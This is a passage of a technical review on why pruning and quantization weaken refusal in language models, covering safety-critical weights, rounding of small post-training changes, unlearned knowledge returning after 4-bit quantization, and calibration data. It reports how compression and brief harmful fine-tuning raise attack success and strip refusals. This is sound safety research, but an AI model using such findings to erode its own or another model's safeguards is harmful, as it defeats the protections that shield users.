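Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) found in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* that pruning methods with the same sparsity and a similar effect on ability did very different amounts of damage to refusal. The damage should have been similar if the number or size of the removed weights determined the loss of safety. They pruned half the weights in the language part of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text, with three methods that all scored weights on harmless examples. Attack success is the average over two sets of harmful prompts, and utility is the average over two tests of image understanding.

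| Version of Qwen2.5-VL | Attack success | Utility | Attack success after restoring some weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 90.8 | – |
| SparseGPT | 3.1% | 87.3 | 2.7% |
| SNIP | 6.4% | 88.7 | 4.2% |
| Wanda | 14.5% | 88.6 | 11.0% |

Wanda and SNIP reduced the model's utility by almost the same amount, but Wanda raised attack success by 12.6 points and SNIP by 4.5. SparseGPT reduced utility the most and safety the least. It adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes, much as GPTQ compensates for rounding errors, and this may also help preserve refusals. Refusal evidently depends more on which weights are removed than on how many.

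Li, Yi and colleagues then tried to repair the pruned models by restoring some of the original weights. To find the attention heads (units that each relate tokens to one another in their own way) that mattered most for safety, they nearly silenced one head at a time and measured how much the model's response to harmful prompts changed. Within the most important heads, they restored pruned weights that had high safety scores and utility scores just below the cutoff.

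Across six vision-language models pruned with Wanda, the selective repair recovered between 15% and 104% of the lost safety by restoring at most about two in every 10,000 pruned weights. Restoring whole heads in Qwen2.5-VL brought back 650 times as many weights but worked no better. Attack success on one test was 11.2% with no repair, 9.0% with the selective repair and 9.4% with whole heads restored, a difference of two prompts out of 500 between the two repairs. Most of the weights in those heads therefore contributed nothing to the recovery. Li, Yi and colleagues did not compare the selected weights with an equally small random set, so some of the improvement could come from restoring any weights in important heads.

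The results for text-only models are weaker. After pruning with Wanda, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 23 of 100 AdvBench requests, up from four, and the repair brought that down to 19. Qwen2.5-7B went from zero to six, then down to four after the repair. These reductions of four and two prompts could be chance. Pruning still clearly damaged Llama's refusals more than its general ability, because its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 82.2% before and after.

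Pruning doesn't always harm safety. Li, Yi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hasan, Rugina and Wang, who found that light pruning improved resistance to jailbreaks and attributed this to sharper attention. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal depends on the weights that pruning removes first.

### Protecting weights and channels by use

Two other interventions protect parts of a model according to how it responds to harmful prompts. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) modifies dynamic pruning, which chooses which channels to drop for each batch of prompts. The ordinary method, probe pruning, scores channels on the current prompts and blends in scores from general text. The modified method also compares the current activations with stored ones from harmful and harmless prompts. When the current activations are closer to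 the harmful ones, it keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts.

At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B refused 57% of WildJailbreak prompts with this protection, 38% with ordinary probe pruning and 32% with random channel pruning. Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate with the protection was 13% higher, in relative terms, than with probe pruning. These prompts include harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so a higher refusal rate could mean more caution about everything. Patel and colleagues therefore also scored the models against the unpruned model's decisions. At the same ratio, the protected Llama model reached 74% accuracy. Their table gives 62% for probe pruning, but their text gives 57.5%.

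Patel and colleagues chose which channels to protect by their activity and ignored the size of the weights. Their result fits the idea that refusal relies on parts of the model that harmful prompts activate. But they assume, without testing, that the most active channels include those that produce refusal. Harmful prompts also activate channels for grammar and meaning, and keeping those intact would help the model give a sensible refusal.

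Al Hakim and colleagues applied a similar idea to quantization. They kept the most important weights at 16 bits and rounded the others to 4. Each weight's safety score is

safety score = average squared gradient on harmful requests − β × average squared gradient on ordinary instructions

where β sets how much the ordinary instructions count. Unlike SNIP and Wanda, this score does not multiply by the weight, so a tiny weight and a huge one can rank equally. Al Hakim and colleagues report that the method reduced the loss of safety. They ranked weights on the sum of this score and a similar one for fairness, however, so the protected set contains more than safety weights. Keeping any weights at 16 bits also removes some rounding error, and the result favours a special role for safety weights only if protecting the same number of random weights helps less.

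### How separate is safety from other abilities?

All of these methods assume that some weights matter more for safety than for other abilities. Results from Wei and colleagues suggest that the separation is only partial. They took the top 5% of safety weights in Llama-2-7B and excluded any that were also in the top 5% for utility, which left 2.4% of all weights. About half of the most important safety weights were therefore also among the most important utility weights, compared with one in 20 if the two lists were unrelated. The overlap was larger in attention layers than in feed-forward layers. Li, Yi and colleagues also concluded that safety and utility are entangled, because the weights that contribute most to one tend to contribute to the other.

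The information needed to recognize harm is even more widespread in the model. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads, and about half of the classifiers distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones with more than 95% accuracy. Removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers weakened refusal less than removing the safety-specific weights did, for the same loss of general ability. A small set of weights may be needed to turn this information into a refusal.

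Protecting those weights does not guarantee refusal either. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the others on ordinary instructions, which is known to weaken refusal. After 100 training examples, attack success was 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with two-thirds of the weights frozen. Freezing helped more after only ten examples, when it reduced attack success from 53% to 23%. Training can apparently weaken refusal by changing only the unfrozen weights. A loss of refusal therefore doesn't prove that the safety-specific weights were removed or damaged.

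The partial overlap gives refusal some protection from pruning. A method that preserves ordinary abilities will also preserve the half of the top safety weights that those abilities share. Many of the rest may survive too, because pruning at 50% keeps the upper half of the utility ranking, and a weight outside the top 5% can still be well within that half. This fits Chhabra and Khalili's finding that compliance barely changed in the Wanda build they calibrated on ordinary instructions.

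A direct test of the small-weight claim would record where each safety-specific weight ranks by size in its row. If many are in the smallest half, magnitude pruning should remove them, and pruning the original model again while keeping only those weights in place should preserve most of the refusals lost the first time. If few are, the loss of refusals under magnitude pruning must come from general damage or from small weights acting together.

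## Is the change made by safety training too small to survive rounding?

Refusal could also be fragile because safety training changes the weights only a little. If the change is much smaller than a quantization step, most weights round to the same value they would have without safety training. The compressed chat model would then resemble a compressed copy of the pretrained model, which never learned to refuse. Grammar, knowledge and arithmetic would survive because the model learned them in pretraining.

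Some stages of post-training move the weights by far less than one rounding step. Such a change can still survive rounding because thousands of weights contribute to each output.

### How far post-training moves the weights

The post-training delta is the change in a model's weights during post-training. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured the deltas of several openly released models and divided the norm of each by the norm of the weights. The table gives results for the pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example conversations) of Olmo-3-7B, and for the smaller OLMo-2-1B.

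| Change to the weights | Size relative to the weights | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| A long stretch of pretraining | 0.37–0.38 | 0.8–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.00085 | 1,452 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.00053 | 563 |

Leverage is Shiromani's measure of how much a weight change affects next-token predictions, compared with a random change of the same size. Preference training moved the weights by less than a thousandth of their norm, but in a direction that affected predictions far more than a random one would.

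The error from 4-bit rounding is about a hundred times as large as the change made by safety training. If the 64 weights in a group follow a bell curve, the largest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from zero. The rounding step is then 2.5 / 7 = 0.36 standard deviations, and the typical rounding error is 0.36 / √12, or about a tenth of the weight norm. This is close to the roughly 9% that Kaya measured in real models.

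A rounding error of 9% implies a rounding step of about 0.31 times the typical weight. If OLMo-2-1B rounds like Kaya's models, preference training moved its typical weight by 1/370 of a step. Supervised fine-tuning moved the typical weight of Olmo-3-7B by about half a step, and the total change in its weights was larger than the rounding error. The change made by safety training can therefore be too small to survive rounding only in models that learned to refuse mainly through preference training or reinforcement learning. These measured changes also include everything else that each stage taught, so the part due to safety examples could be smaller.

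### Why a small change can survive

*QUAIL* (2026) argues formally that rounding can erase the changes made by unlearning, which is training a model to forget something. It divides the range of weights into intervals one step wide and observes that a weight that moves by less than half a step will often stay in its interval. The paper concludes that if a substantial fraction of the weights stay in their intervals, the models before and after training become indistinguishable once quantized. But this conclusion does not account for the weights that do change intervals.

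Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.02, and safety training adds 0.001 to each one. Of 20 weights spaced evenly from 0.0005 to 0.0195, those below 0.01 round to 0 and the rest round to 0.02. After training, only the weight that started at 0.0095 rounds differently, to 0.02 instead of 0. The rounded weights therefore change by 0.02 in total, exactly what training added (20 × 0.001). Rounding has concentrated the change in 5% of the weights but preserved its average.

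Each output of a layer adds up thousands of weights multiplied by their inputs. Suppose 4,096 weights all change by 0.001 and push the output the same way, with inputs of size 1. Before rounding, the output moves by 4.1. After rounding, about 205 weights jump by 0.02, which again moves the output by 4.1 on average. The number of jumps varies by chance, which adds noise of about 0.28. In general, for n weights that each change by δ under a step s,

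signal = n × δ

noise = √(n × δ × (s − δ))

The table applies the formula to other cases. The last row uses the sizes estimated for OLMo-2-1B, in units of its typical weight.

| Change and step | Weights pushing together | Signal | Noise | Signal / noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 under 0.02 | 4,096 | 4.1 | 0.28 | 15 |
| 0.001 under 0.02 | 123 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 under 0.02 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.7 |
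| 0.00085 under 0.31 | 4,096 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The second row assumes that only 3% of the weights in a row of 4,096 are responsible for refusal, roughly the share Wei and colleagues found to be specific to safety. The signal is then much more easily lost in the rounding noise. With only ten weights, there is a 60% chance that none of them crosses a rounding boundary and the change disappears. The signal-to-noise ratio also shrinks as the change gets smaller. For a delta ten times smaller than OLMo-2-1B's, signal and noise would be about equal even if all 4,096 weights contributed to the signal.

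The derivation assumes that the changes push in the same direction and that the original weights are spread evenly between the allowed values. If the changes partly cancel, the signal shrinks but the noise doesn't. If the original weights are already at allowed values, rounding entirely erases any change smaller than half the gap between those values.

Storing a model in 16 bits is a mild example of this second failure. Shiromani repeated OLMo-2-1B's preference training with 32-bit weights, then rounded them to bf16, the 16-bit format. About 48% of the weights returned to exactly their starting values, yet leverage changed by only 3%. Larger changes in the remaining weights evidently produced most of the effect. This shows that a model can safely lose half the entries of its delta. But a 4-bit step is much larger than the gap between neighbouring bf16 values, so 4-bit rounding could erase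 far more of the delta, and the experiment doesn't show that a model can safely lose nearly all of it.

The third assumption, that rounding errors are independent, is probably too pessimistic across layers. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compared original and quantized models layer by layer and found that, in pretrained models, the error added by each block tends to oppose the error already in its input. Removing this opposition sharply increased the final error. It is unclear whether pretrained models also cancel part of the signal from post-training.

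A weight change can survive rounding and still lose its effect on behaviour, because quantization also adds rounding error. The effect of a weight change on a model's predictions grows approximately with the square of its size. In OLMo-2-1B, the rounding error is 106 times as large as the change made by preference training, so it would have about 11,000 times the effect if both changes had the same effect for their size. But the preference-training change has 1,452 times the effect of a random change of the same size. If rounding error acts like random noise, it therefore disturbs the model's predictions on ordinary text about eight times as much as preference training changed them. If rounding overwhelms safety training in this way without erasing it, the model would move in a direction unrelated to its pretrained state, and it could refuse either more or less often.

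### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

The best evidence that rounding can erase such a change comes from unlearning, which, like safety training, suppresses something the model could otherwise do. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, trained them to forget part of that text, and then quantized them. With unlearning methods that also try to protect other knowledge, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

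The table gives the news results at 16 and 4 bits. The scores measure how closely a model's answers match the correct ones. Gradient ascent trains the model to give the text it should forget a lower probability, and negative preference optimization treats that text as a rejected reply. One version of each method protects the remaining knowledge by continuing to train on it, and the other penalizes changes to the model's predictions about it.

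| Model | Questions about forgotten articles | Questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty | 27.1 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 45.8 |
| Negative preference, continued training | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |
| Negative preference, penalty | 36.6 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 48.8 |
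| Trained without the forgotten articles | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |

After quantization, all four unlearned models scored close to the quantized version of the model before unlearning. They recovered the forgotten knowledge and most of the knowledge they were meant to keep but that unlearning had damaged. Undoing the unlearning would produce both effects, while rounding noise would be unlikely to. The model that never saw the forgotten articles gained only 2.9 points, so quantization did not make models better at guessing the answers.

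Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the small learning rates used in unlearning, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ in common benchmarks, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for pretraining Llama-3-8B. The weights barely move, so most of them round to the same values as they did before unlearning. If the largest weight in a group is 200, weights between −12.5 and 12.5 round to zero with 4 bits, while only those between −0.78 and 0.78 do with 8 bits. An 8-bit version should therefore preserve smaller changes, and the 8-bit versions did behave much like the full-precision ones.

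However, a 4-bit weight can be affected by changes much smaller than 12.5, which the explanation treats as the minimum. A weight of 12.4 needs to move by only 0.1 to round differently. Under the averaging argument, a coordinated change would survive, so these unlearning changes were probably either extremely small or poorly coordinated. Unlearning with protection must remove some text from the model while keeping closely related text. This may depend on changes that nearly cancel on most inputs, and the noise from rounding could upset that balance.

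Larger changes survived rounding. Zhang and colleagues repeated the unlearning with higher learning rates, but only in the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. In the Harry Potter test, a score for reciting the novels word for word had risen to 75.6 at 4 bits under gradient ascent with the penalty. With the larger changes, the score was 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. As a result of these changes, one of the modified models gave less truthful and less accurate answers to general questions.

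*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also found that ordinary unlearning in Llama-2-7B weakened most at 4 bits, while 8-bit versions generally stayed close to the full-precision model. But *KUDA* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that alters a model's internal representations of the text, and its effects mostly persisted at both 8 and 4 bits.

In the unlearning results, plain rounding, AWQ and GPTQ restored nearly the same amount of forgotten knowledge. For gradient ascent with the penalty, the three scores were 50.9, 49.8 and 49.3. This is expected if rounding erases the change made by unlearning, because all three methods have steps much larger than that change. Refusal rates, in contrast, vary widely between 4-bit builds of the same model, so erasure of the safety training change in all of them can't be the main cause of that variation.

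### Compressing only the delta

The size of each weight change may not matter much to what a model learns in post-training. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) kept the pretrained weights at full precision and reduced the changes from post-training to one bit per weight. It keeps only the sign of each change and multiplies every sign in a matrix by the same scale, which starts as the average absolute change. For example, changes of +0.001, −0.003, +0.002 and −0.002 become +0.002, −0.002, +0.002 and −0.002. The method then adjusts the scales on ordinary web text so that the model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model.

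If the changes follow a bell curve, this compression introduces an error of about 60% of the delta's norm. The model still keeps most of what it learned, as the results for Llama-2-7B show. TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores are percentages, and MT-Bench tests conversation.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0 | 13.6 | – |
| Chat model | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
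| Pretrained with one-bit delta | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| Pretrained with the delta's 16 strongest directions | 42.4 | 5.1 | 4.99 |

In the last row, keeping only a few strong directions of change lost the improvement in mathematics, so post-training had evidently spread its effect over many directions. By the averaging argument, such a widely spread change should survive rounding. But BitDelta leaves the pretrained weights intact, so the delta is never obscured by a rounding error a hundred times its size. These benchmarks also don't measure refusal.

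In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested BitDelta on chat models fine-tuned in ways that made them comply with harmful requests. They compressed either the whole model or only the delta. Because the chat models were safe before this fine-tuning, erasing the delta would make them safer. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After | GPTQ on all weights | 8-bit on all weights | One-bit delta |
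|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.10 | 3.34 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 1.13 |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona | 1.10 | 2.64 | 2.70 | 2.67 | 1.00 |

Compressing only the delta, the change that training made to the weights, restored refusal almost completely. Compressing the whole model with GPTQ did nothing to restore it, even after training on just ten examples. If ordinary rounding erased small changes, the GPTQ builds should have recovered some of the original model's safety. GPTQ usually rounds weights to 4 bits, so this is good evidence against erasure. The initial learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, only twice the 10⁻⁵ used in one of the unlearning benchmarks, so small training steps alone don't explain why unlearning fails to survive quantization.

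The one-bit result suggests that a change to refusal can be easier to lose than a gain in ability. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.0% after the harmful fine-tuning and was still 53.0% with the one-bit delta. The model kept about three-fifths of its gain in accuracy but almost none of the increase in harmfulness. Safety training might be similarly easy to lose if someone compressed its delta this way. The effect was weaker in other models. Mistral-7B's harmfulness score fell only from 4.68 to 4.20, and Qwen2-7B barely became more harmful after training on the 100 examples, so there was little safety to recover.

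### Measuring how much of a delta survives

In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) directly measured how much of a delta remains after 4-bit rounding. They used two methods to give Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for pandas. They trained some copies on number sequences written by another copy that had been instructed to prefer pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the preference still carried over, an effect called subliminal learning. They trained other copies on ordinary text that mentioned pandas, and control copies on neutral number sequences.

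To measure survival, Masud and Shefa quantized both the fine-tuned model and the original. If d is the difference between their weights before rounding and d_Q the difference after it, then

survival = (d_Q · d) / (d · d)

A survival of 1 means the quantized models differ by the full delta along its original direction, and 0 means rounding has erased the delta. The two 4-bit methods compared, HQQ and NF4, had rounding errors within 4% of each other in size. In the copies trained on number sequences, survival was 0.998 with HQQ and 0.994 with NF4, as the averaging argument predicts. The table shows how likely the models were to name the panda as their favourite animal.

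| Training | 16 bits | HQQ, 4 bits | NF4, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral number sequences | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| Panda lover's number sequences | 53–56% | 61–67% | 28–30% |
| Text that mentions pandas | 51% | 50–52% | 51–53% |

Relative to the controls, the subliminal preference grew under one method and shrank by about 70% under the other, although almost all of the delta survived under both. A surviving delta therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour survives. Shuffling the HQQ errors within each group of 64 weights also changed the preference's strength to between 0.22 and 1.58 times its 16-bit value. The pattern of the added error evidently matters, as it did for refusal in Kaya's matched perturbations.

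Survival measures only what remains along the delta's original direction, not the new differences that rounding creates between the two models. The rounding errors of the fine-tuned and original models had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with HQQ and 0.96 with NF4. If the two models' errors are equal in size, the difference between them is about half as large as either error under HQQ and about a quarter as large under NF4. This extra noise could strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

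Training on text about pandas took only nine steps to produce an equally strong preference, and it changed the weights less than training on number sequences did. According to the erasure account, the smaller change should have been more fragile, but the preference kept nearly all its strength under both methods. Masud and Shefa tested one model, one harmless preference and two training runs of each kind, so the result may not carry over to refusal. If it does, the way a model learned to refuse could matter more than how far its weights moved.

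### Does a compressed chat model move towards its base?

Another argument that models revert to their pretrained state concerns further training rather than rounding. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are elastic: further fine-tuning pulls them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. In their theory, a small amount of new training data disturbs a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. The pretraining data is vastly larger than the safety data, so the model should lose its safety training much faster than its pretraining.

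In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe conversations, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe conversations started out safer but lost safety faster during the unsafe fine-tuning, until the decline slowed. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

This supports the idea that safety training is shallow, but rounding differs from fine-tuning on unsafe text, which follows a gradient that favours unsafe replies. Rounding follows no gradient, and a weight's position between two allowed values has no obvious connection to what the model learned in pretraining. The pattern of safety losses also looks different. Prasad and Pal found the clearest loss after 4-bit quantization in the model that was least safe beforehand, whereas Ji and colleagues found that safety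 declined fastest under fine-tuning in the safest models.

A direct test would compare a quantized chat model with both its original and its pretrained base. On harmful prompts, a researcher could record the refusal margin at the first word, g, in all three models and calculate

return towards base = (g of chat − g of quantized chat) / (g of chat − g of base)

If the margin is 4 in the chat model, −6 in the base and 3 in the quantized chat model, the return is 1/10, because rounding has moved the margin 1 of the 10 points back to the base. A value near 1 would mean that rounding had undone the safety training. However, any error that weakens refusal also gives a positive value, so the test needs two controls. If rounding is undoing the safety training, random errors of the same size should produce less return, and other traits from post-training, such as tone and formatting, should also move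 towards the base. Repeating the test with a delta twice as large would show whether larger changes survive better, as they did in the unlearning experiments.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, provide some of this comparison. They say that quantization makes models revert to unsafe behaviour, and developed a method to counter it. They tested it with both weights and activations rounded to 4 bits. The method adjusts a transformation applied before rounding, so that the quantized model's predictions stay close to the chat model's and move away from the pretrained model's. The push away applies only to the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between those two models. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. OSTQuant is the method they built on.

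| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | Average accuracy, 11 tasks | SafetyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.14 | 67.2% | 50.3% |
| Chat model | 7.23 | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Chat model, plain 4-bit rounding | 118.39 | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| Chat model, OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3% | 57.5% |
| Chat model, push away from pretrained | 8.41 | 65.5% | 60.1% |

With OSTQuant, the safety score fell about two-fifths of the way to the pretrained model's. But perplexity rose, when a return to the pretrained model would have lowered it, and accuracy fell below that of both reference models. Plain rounding took the safety score far below the pretrained model's, which a return to that model can't explain. General damage explains these results at least as well as a return to the pretrained model does.

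Pushing the model away from its pretrained version recovered 2.6 points of safety. We would expect this if compression makes the model revert towards that version, but the method also concentrates on the tokens that post-training changed most, and protecting those would help against any kind of error. The gain is also fairly small compared with the variation between settings. With 5, 10, 50 and 100 tokens instead of 500, the safety scores were 57.0, 58.4, 57.4 and 59.1. SafetyBench is also a weak test of refusal, since Kharinaev and colleagues found that removing a model's refusal directions left its SafetyBench score unchanged.

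Reversion also predicts that quantization should only weaken refusals, but the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B refused more jailbreak prompts than the original. The builds that lost the most refusals would be the best ones to test directly. Meta has released the pretrained version of Llama-3.2-1B, so a researcher could compare it with Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of the chat model and measure both how far they moved back towards the base and how much of the delta survived.

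## Does calibration on harmless text explain the loss?

The text used to calibrate a compression method usually comes from web pages or encyclopedias, which contain few harmful requests and even fewer refusals. Minimizing error on this text does not directly protect the parts of the model that only harmful requests activate, so refusals could weaken while the abilities that the text exercises survive.

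Calibration on harmless text could explain the loss with AWQ, GPTQ and Wanda, but not with plain rounding or magnitude pruning, which use no calibration data. If it is the main cause, adding harmful requests to the calibration data should preserve refusals, while adding more ordinary text should not. Methods without calibration data should also weaken refusals no more than they weaken other abilities.

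### How a method can pick the wrong weights

A weight can matter for refusal even if its input is very small on ordinary text. GPTQ and AWQ, like Wanda, do little to protect such a weight. If its input is 50 times larger on harmful requests than on the calibration text, the same change to the weight causes 2,500 times more squared error on those requests, but GPTQ tries to minimize the error only on the calibration text.

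This can go wrong even when the new input isn't unusually large. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove this with a two-weight example in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*. In a version with round numbers, the original weights are −0.1 and 1, the compressed weights must be whole numbers, and every calibration input is (1, 0.1). The original output on that input is −0.1 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.

| Weights | Output on the calibration input (1, 0.1) | Squared error | Output on the new input (0, 1) | Squared error |
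|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: −0.1 and 1 | 0 | – | 1 | – |
| Nearest allowed values: 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest calibration error: 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second weight is already an allowed value, so it needs no rounding. But a method that minimizes calibration error sets it to 0, because that gives a perfect output on the calibration text. This makes the output completely wrong on the new input, which is about the same size as the calibration input. In the full proof, the calibration inputs also vary slightly, so both choices have some calibration error, but setting the weight to 0 still has less.

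GPTQ's procedure leads to this choice. Rounding −0.1 up to 0 adds 0.1 to the output. GPTQ cancels this by lowering the second weight by 1, because the second input is only 0.1. Plain rounding can never move a weight that far, since it changes each weight by at most half a step. If the second input were weak on ordinary text and strong on harmful requests, the model would lose whatever that weight contributed to refusal.

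In this example, a little harmful text in the sample would prevent the mistake. Suppose a share p of the calibration inputs were (0, 1). Setting both weights to 0 would give an average error of p, while rounding them to the nearest values would give 0.01 × (1 − p). Once p is above about 1%, the second weight would no longer be set to 0. Real layers have thousands of weights, so their threshold could be very different.

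Calibrating on more ordinary text would not help, because it would only give a more accurate measurement of the same error. Zhao and colleagues proved this for any method that finds the exact minimum, and tested it on a 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B. They adjusted the rounded weights to reduce the calibration error, using between 16 and 256 passages of text. The error fell further as the sample grew, but perplexity rose by orders of magnitude.

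### A mismatch that also affects ordinary text

Reducing calibration error can make a model worse even on text like the calibration text. Zhao and colleagues took 3-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B and made 560 small changes to each, every one of which reduced a single layer's calibration error. On other passages from the same collection, 74% of the changes to the AWQ build raised its perplexity, as did 47% of the changes to the GPTQ build.

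The mismatch therefore damages general ability too, so it can't by itself explain why refusals suffer more. It could explain the difference only if harmful requests differed more from the calibration text than benchmark questions do. This is plausible but uncertain, since WikiText-2, the collection of Wikipedia articles used in these experiments, isn't much like mathematics problems either.

Zhao and colleagues also developed a correction that protects against changes in the inputs but slightly increases calibration error. At 4 bits it raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks in all eight combinations of model and method, but only by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The mismatch therefore seems to do little harm to 4-bit models on ordinary tasks. If the same correction restored many refusals, that would be good evidence that the mismatch matters more for harmful requests.

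### One pruning method, two calibration sets

Chhabra and Khalili compared the two kinds of calibration text by pruning Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B twice each with Wanda, changing only the calibration set. They drew the first set from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and used a phrase search to remove anything related to safety. The second set contained harmful AdvBench requests that Llama-2-7B had refused, along with its refusals. They then measured attack success on 100 other AdvBench requests.

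| Model and test | Original | Wanda, refused harmful requests | Wanda, ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, adversarial suffix | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B, plain request | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B, five sampled replies | 27% | 26% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B, adversarial suffix | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B, plain request | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B, five sampled replies | 5% | 8% | 12% |

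Pruned models calibrated on ordinary instructions were never safer than those calibrated on refused requests. When attacks included an adversarial suffix, pruning with ordinary instructions raised attack success by 15 points in Llama-2-7B and 12 points in Llama-3-8B. Calibrating on refused requests instead avoided 11 and 9 of those points, about three-quarters of the increase in each model.

The benchmark scores also fit the mechanism. Before any repair, the Llama-2-7B build calibrated on ordinary instructions averaged 61.2% on five general benchmarks, and the one calibrated on refusals averaged 59.5%. For Llama-3-8B, the scores were 61.7% and 61.4%. In both models, each calibration set better preserved the kind of behaviour it contained, although the accuracy difference for Llama-3-8B is negligible.

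These results probably overstate the benefit of harmful calibration text in general. Both the calibration and test requests came from AdvBench, whose prompts resemble one another, so the pruned models may have kept what they needed for AdvBench in particular. Each test used 100 requests, and at that sample size the two suffix gaps are only about twice as large as chance would typically produce. A test on harmful requests from another source would show how far the benefit extends.

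Pruning can change a weight more than 4-bit quantization does, so the calibration text may have less effect on quantized models, especially those made with AWQ. Wanda can delete a large weight if its input is small on the calibration text, while AWQ still rounds that weight to a nearby value. GPTQ is in between, because it can move a weight by more than one quantization step to cancel other errors.

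### Calibration is not fine-tuning

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report far larger effects of data on quantized models. They compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with three methods that use example conversations, and gave each method ten examples from one of three sets. The first set held ordinary conversations, the second paired harmless-looking instructions with replies meant to make the model obedient, and the third paired harmful requests with harmful replies.

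Quantizing Llama-2 to 4 bits with ordinary conversations as calibration data raised its attack success rate from 0.3% to between 17% and 42%, depending on the method. Using obedient or harmful examples instead raised it to between 71% and 85%. Gemma showed the same pattern, starting from 9.2%. The text and the table in *Q-resafe* disagree by up to about 15 points on some of these figures, but in both, the obedient and harmful examples raised attack success much more than ordinary conversations did.

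However, all three methods train the model on the examples. LLM-QAT adjusts all the weights during quantization, QLoRA trains small added matrices, and AQLM fine-tunes the compressed model. Calibration only measures how the model responds to a text, to work out which errors matter. Fine-tuning on a harmful reply makes the model more likely to write that reply. Liu, Sun and colleagues made the uncompressed Llama-2-7B-Chat much more harmful by fine-tuning it on ten examples of an obedient persona.

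The 8-bit builds support this reading. Rounding to 8 bits barely changes the weights, so it should do almost no damage. Yet in Llama-2, attack success at 8 bits was between 15% and 42% with ordinary conversations, and between 65% and 83% with the other two sets. Most of the damage at 4 bits must therefore come from the training. Rounding seems to add more damage below 4 bits. With AQLM and ordinary conversations, attack success rose from 18.5% at 4 bits to 28.6% at 3 bits and 40.1% at 2 bits.

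Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ, which does no training. They list it as needing no data, although it uses ordinary text to measure activations. They attacked the AWQ builds by varying sampling settings such as temperature, and reported an attack success rate of 42.4% for the 4-bit Llama-2. This should be compared with the original model under the same settings, which complied with 25.1% of requests, not with the 0.3% from the standard test.

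Across six sampling settings, 4-bit AWQ raised Llama-2's attack success by 4.5 to 17.3 points, and 8-bit AWQ by 3.4 to 15.9. Rounding seems unlikely to cause nearly the same loss at both precisions, so part of it may come from another difference between the original and the AWQ builds, such as the software that ran them.

### A new objective for the same harmless text

If calibrating on harmless text fully explained the loss, changing the objective while keeping the same text shouldn't restore safety. Wee and colleagues partly tested this by comparing several objectives for Llama-3.1-8B on the same 128 WikiText-2 samples.

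Three of the objectives keep the quantized model close to the original chat model by minimizing the squared error, the difference in next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary, or that difference over only the most probable tokens. The last objective also pushes the quantized model away from the pretrained model.

| Objective | Perplexity | SafetyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model, no compression | 7.23 | 62.6% |
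| Squared error | 8.37 | 57.2% |
| All next-token probabilities | 8.28 | 58.0% |
| Most probable tokens only | 8.29 | 57.5% |
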